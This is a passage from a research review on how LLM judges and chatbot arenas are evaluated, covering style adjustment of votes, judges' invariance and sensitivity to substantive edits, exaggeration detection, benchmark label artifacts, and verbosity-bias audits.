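A researcher also can't choose the features by how well they predict votes, because a feature that reflects merit improves prediction too. The regression classified 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting alone and 64.2% with every feature. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This shows which chatbots' positions depend on the adjustment, but the true ranking may not lie between them, because unmeasured style can affect both.

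### Recorded votes compared with experiments

Recorded votes cover far more chatbots and requests than most experiments. People cast them while using the site for their own purposes, and no rewriting model has altered the answers. The votes are good evidence of how style correlates with winning in real use, and of how much a ranking depends on how style is treated.

A weight can be read as the effect of changing an answer's style, which rewriting experiments try to estimate, only under a strong assumption. Style must be unrelated to anything else voters value, once the regression has accounted for the chatbots and the other measured features. This assumption fails if answers that are more correct or complete than usual also tend to be longer or better organised. For maths problems, a researcher could check correctness and add it to the regression, but most requests to a chatbot have no single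 correct answer.

Experiments support some of these associations more than others. *Judging the Judges* found a mild human preference for headings and lists, which suggests that formatting wins some votes by itself. But in reward models, Reber and colleagues' double rewriting removed much of the apparent preference for longer answers, which suggests that a simple length adjustment could remove credit for other qualities.

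When formatting is the only style variable in a regression on Compar:IA's data, bold text is associated with 30% higher odds of winning if people vote after one exchange, but only 7% higher odds if they vote after several. People may rely less on visible structure once they have seen more of each chatbot, or those who continue a conversation may have different kinds of requests. Randomly adding or removing bold text would distinguish between these explanations. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for arenas to run such experiments.

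Adjustment is safer for features that have nothing to do with an answer's content. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through, and added two terms to correct for biases in those votes. One adjusts for an answer being on the left. If Arena assigns the sides at random, this term removes nothing but bias. The other adjusts for a chatbot having the same developer as the chatbot that wrote the earlier replies. This adjustment is harder to justify fully, because such a chatbot may continue the conversation more consistently, and a user could reasonably prefer it for that.

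## Whether judges notice changes of substance

The methods described so far test whether a verdict changes when only the presentation does. A useless judge that called every answer "good" would pass all of these tests, so testing a judge also requires changing something that matters and checking whether the verdict changes.

A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still often choose the wrong answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 when asked the same questions again. But it chose the answer in one particular position in about 69% of comparisons, and it had the lowest accuracy of all (64.5%) on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

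Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often 25 judges gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. They point out that a judge can score perfectly on this measure by being wrong about every item in the same way under both wordings.

### Why one score isn't enough

*Invariance* is the share of presentation-only edits after which the verdict stays the same. *Sensitivity* is the share of substantive edits after which it changes. A good judge needs both to be high. These invented judges show what happens if a researcher averages the two:

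| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the same verdict | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Steady, but misses most changes of substance | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Unsteady, but notices most changes of substance | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The last two judges need different remedies. Averaging verdicts over several rewordings might help the unsteady judge, but the steady one would mostly miss the same changes each time. A perfect average score would identify a perfect judge, but below that, different judges can tie, and changing the formula would only change which ones do. The score also depends on the mix of test items. If nine edits in ten affect only presentation, a judge that never changes its verdict passes 90% of the test.

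In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 violated the grading criteria and 16 met them. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 15 of the acceptable records correctly but only 11 of the violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 12 of the acceptable records and 14 of the violations correctly. Both were right 26 times out of 32, but the equal totals hide a difference in their mistakes. Somebody screening for dangerous behaviour would prefer Gemini's, because it missed fewer violations. With so few records, the difference between the models could be chance. Both kinds of edit changed the substance, so these figures don't measure invariance.

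### Claims that go further than their evidence

Jianlin Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both rates for one question, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They started with sentences that matched their evidence and had a language model make one small edit to each. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all" or extending a result to a larger population. Others stated the claim more firmly, for example by changing "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise". Control edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of the clauses.

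A model from a second family checked that each edit left the facts unchanged. Three people then read every pair, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. The judges were models from families other than these two.

Using people for that decision was important because a test that relied on a model would have contained only changes that a model could already recognize as strengthening the claim. In an earlier version, the checking model also had to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim. In one check, it rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but judging that it didn't matter.

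The annotators agreed on 85% of the 478 pairs. They confirmed the intended direction for 246 of 288 substantive edits, but only 96 of 190 control edits remained. The two control types that made sentences longer fell below the required 75% agreement, so Jianlin Chen and colleagues dropped both. The padding at first included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. After a filter removed those, one annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim about it. The invariance figure therefore covers formatting, register and clause order, but not length.

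### Comparing judges at matched invariance

Each judge graded the sentences, and a cut-off turned its grades into verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the original sentence a 4 and the exaggerated one a 3. The verdict changes if the cut-off is 3.5 but not if it is 2.5, even though the grades are the same. Harmless edits will also change the verdict more often if the cut-off is set where many grades fall. Comparing judges at arbitrary cut-offs could therefore make one look more perceptive just because its verdicts are less stable.

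Jianlin Chen and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and compared the judges' sensitivity where invariance was at least 0.90:

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Usable cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 9 |
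| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 6 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 32% of the edits that should have changed it and about 5% of those that shouldn't have. They did much better than if they had ignored the text, but they still missed about two thirds of the exaggerations.

The matching is only approximate. GLM had two usable cut-offs and DeepSeek had nine, so GLM's excess invariance couldn't be exchanged for sensitivity in such small steps. A judge can also lower its grade without crossing the cut-off, which counts as missing the change, and Jianlin Chen and colleagues accept that this may understate sensitivity. Noise probably explains little of Haiku's lead, although Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. Random regrading should also change verdicts after the control edits,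 and that happened only 8% of the time.

Their formula counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction, so a judge that rated the exaggerated sentence higher would appear sensitive. A judge could plausibly make this mistake, because the AI reviewers tested by Li and colleagues gave papers higher ratings after rewrites made the papers' claims bolder.

### Wider scope and stronger commitment

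Judges noticed 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim's scope and 26.2% of those that strengthened its commitment, a difference of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges noticed scope edits more often, although for one of them the difference was only 0.3 points. Jianlin Chen and colleagues had predicted a difference of 33 points and said in advance that anything below 10 would refute the idea, so the result was only slightly above their threshold.

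The individual edits show a less tidy pattern:

| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the claim to another domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Commitment | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier ("substantially") | Commitment | 23.5% |
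| Removing a hedge | Commitment | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | Control | 8.4% |
| Making the register more formal | Control | 5.3% |
| Changing the formatting | Control | 2.9% |

The original grouping counts removing a condition as strengthening commitment, but judges noticed it more often than two of the scope edits. Removing a condition arguably widens the scope too, because a result that held only at high pressure is then said to hold generally. Grouping the edits by whether they change an explicit part of the scope or a word of degree or certainty explains 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original grouping. Jianlin Chen and colleagues found this alternative after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. If it holds, it would mean that judges tend to miss changes to small words such as "may" and "substantially", rather than changes in commitment generally.

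### How far the result generalises

The study covers four domains and seven judges, but it tests only one kind of substantive change, and only in English. A judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still catch a wrong number. All the judges are also small or inexpensive models, and their sensitivity ranged from 9% to 56%, so the average is weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

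*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured judges' sensitivity to changes of substance, although Jianlin Chen and colleagues later said that, to their knowledge, nobody in the judge literature had done so. The 2024 study used 1,884 answers made worse in 22 ways, including misspellings, false facts, ignored instructions and calculation errors, and 516 altered answers that deserved the same score as the original. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the damaged versions, and people checked every one. Five judges, all now old, missed the damage more than half the time on average. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but left the score unchanged. Judges did better when they could compare the answer with a reference answer.

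So low sensitivity isn't limited to exaggerated claims, at least among older models. The newer study adds smaller edits and a comparison of judges that are about equally steady.

### Test labels that surface features can predict

Developers usually validate a judge by how often it agrees with a benchmark's labels. This agreement is weak evidence if a method that can't assess quality would also agree with them. Jianlin Chen and colleagues trained three simple predictors on the labels of public benchmarks. One used only the length of each answer, one used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and one used short strings of characters. The table shows how often the best of them picked the answer that the benchmark labels as better. Guessing would be right half the time.

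| Benchmark | Correct from surface features |
| --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

They say the range of 55% to 67% covers five public sets, but it comes from these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains separate ratings for each answer, so it has no pairs to predict.

*RewardBench* describes a design that keeps the better answer from being longer than the worse one, so that a judge can't succeed by favouring length. In the released data, the better answer is still longer in 40.3% of pairs, but always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, so the control made favouring short answers a successful strategy instead. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that formatting can also identify the better answer in this benchmark. In the maths questions, the better answer often puts its result in a box,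 while the worse one puts it after the heading "Answer".

The order of the options can also reveal the correct answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first option could not be distinguished from a perfect one.

Agreement with human votes still has some value despite these results. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's human votes, excluding ties, so they were doing more than the surface predictors. The predictors also had the advantage of learning from each benchmark's own labels. In the two cases where a predictor could be tried on a different benchmark, it did only slightly better than chance (kappa of 0.16 and 0.11). Longer answers may sometimes be better, which is also a problem for regression adjustment for length.

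The labels are a bigger problem when comparing good judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with 83.2% of votes and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 84.9%. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. Models from early 2026 could recognise many outright errors that GPT-4o missed, but a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would hardly have noticed the improvement.

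Norman and colleagues attribute much of MT-Bench's weakness to chance agreement, because kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than the raw agreement percentages. Chance can't explain most of that gap, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels gives a kappa of about 0.77, and they report 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa seems to include.

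### An audit that found almost no verbosity bias

Jianlin Chen and colleagues cite a result from Norman and colleagues' audit that seems to conflict with their own. Norman and colleagues measured *verbosity bias*, a tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their quality, as the correlation on MT-Bench between the verdict and the difference in length. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. If length doesn't affect the verdicts, it is unclear why it should matter that length helps predict the labels.

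The two findings can both be true because one is about judges and the other is about the votes used to check them. People may favour longer answers even if a judge doesn't. A judge that ignores length can also still miss a change of substance, since how often length sways it and how often it misses such changes are separate rates.

The figures for MT-Bench are hard to reconcile, though. In the votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, people chose the longer answer about 70% of the time. A judge that chose the longer answer half the time could agree with at most 80% of those votes, and would reach 80% only if people had chosen the longer answer in every disagreement. Yet 20 of the 21 judges agreed with more than 80%. The two studies selected votes and treated ties differently, so these figures don't prove a conflict, but they suggest the correlation should be well above 0.01.

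The correlations are also suspiciously small. Even if a judge ignored length, a correlation calculated from about 2,400 pairs would typically differ from zero by 0.02, yet all 21 are within about 0.01 of zero. The judges saw the same pairs, so these aren't 21 independent results. Possibly the analysis matched some verdicts with the wrong length differences. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If the analysis kept the length difference from the original order when the answers were swapped, the two orders would cancel and every judge's correlation would be near zero. This is a guess, but the item-level records they plan to release would settle it.

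Even a correct correlation of zero wouldn't show that a judge is unbiased, because the longer answers on MT-Bench may be better on average.

Adding filler to an answer is a more direct test. *Judging the Judges* did this with five of the same models and checked whether each verdict favoured the answer that was actually longer. In the padding column, zero means no preference and a positive figure means the judge favoured the padded answer.

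| Judge | Correlation in the audit | Preference for padded answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The three models with the strongest preference for padding have the three lowest correlations. The same study cut answers short so that they lost real content, and all five models preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Together these tests give something like a two-rate profile for length. Llama was sensitive to missing content but not invariant to filler, while GPT-4o did well on both tests.

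Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single set of instructions and don't claim that verbosity bias is gone. Their recommendation to stop emphasizing this bias in standard pairwise tests still seems premature, because a developer who followed it could choose Llama 3.3 70B as a judge without finding out that it rewards filler.

### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

Researchers built tests of this kind before anyone described a two-rate profile. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 of them, the wrong answer tends to be more appealing. To make many of these, the researchers gave the real instruction to a weak model and a similar one to a stronger model, which produced a polished answer to the wrong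 question. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time.

GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Adding a few rules to the prompt, such as putting the instruction first, raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%, and the best prompt reached 82.8%. ChatGPT did worse than chance, partly because Zeng and colleagues had removed the pairs that ChatGPT judges mostly got right.

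LLMBar also contains early evidence that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When GPT-4 judged each adversarial pair in both orders and then reconciled its reasoning, its two verdicts agreed 96.8% of the time, up from 91.0% with the rules alone, but its accuracy went from 80.8% to 80.3%. Jianlin Chen and colleagues predict the same for other common remedies, such as taking a majority vote among judges, but they haven't tested it.

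*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight newer judges on LLMBar. Adding a fixed string of harmless padding produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in the small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 in MiniMax's models. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. More accurate judges were steadier, but these changes still affected them.

In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse answer is usually the more polished one, so a judge that penalized polish could do well without checking whether the answers followed the instruction. RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using the same styles for correct and incorrect answers. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has about 1,330 test items, each with three correct and three incorrect answers to the same prompt. Each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed one in plain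 text and a detailed one with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. A pair is "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. This design is probably why surface features predict RM-Bench's labels so poorly.

Suppose correctness is worth 1.0 in log-odds, and a more elaborate style adds 1.0, nothing or −1.0:

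| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards elaborate style | 88% | 73% | 50% | 70% |
| Ignores style | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Penalises elaborate style | 50% | 73% | 88% | 70% |

The first and last judges can't be told apart by their averages, and the last would look best on the hard pairs alone. The normal pairs show how well a judge recognises correctness, and the gap between its easy and hard scores shows how much style affects its choices. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses RM-Bench to test a method for removing bias from reward models, likewise states that a judge that relies on content should score highly on all three kinds of pair.

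The table also helps interpret attempts to correct biased judges. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods consistently improved scores on the hard pairs and lowered them on the easy ones, and treats the loss as a drawback. But a judge that stops rewarding style must lose accuracy on the easy pairs, because it was getting some of them right by rewarding style. In the example, accuracy falls by 15 points on the easy pairs and rises by 23 on the hard ones between the first row and the second. The loss would be worrying if accuracy on the normal pairs fell as well, since style can't explain that.
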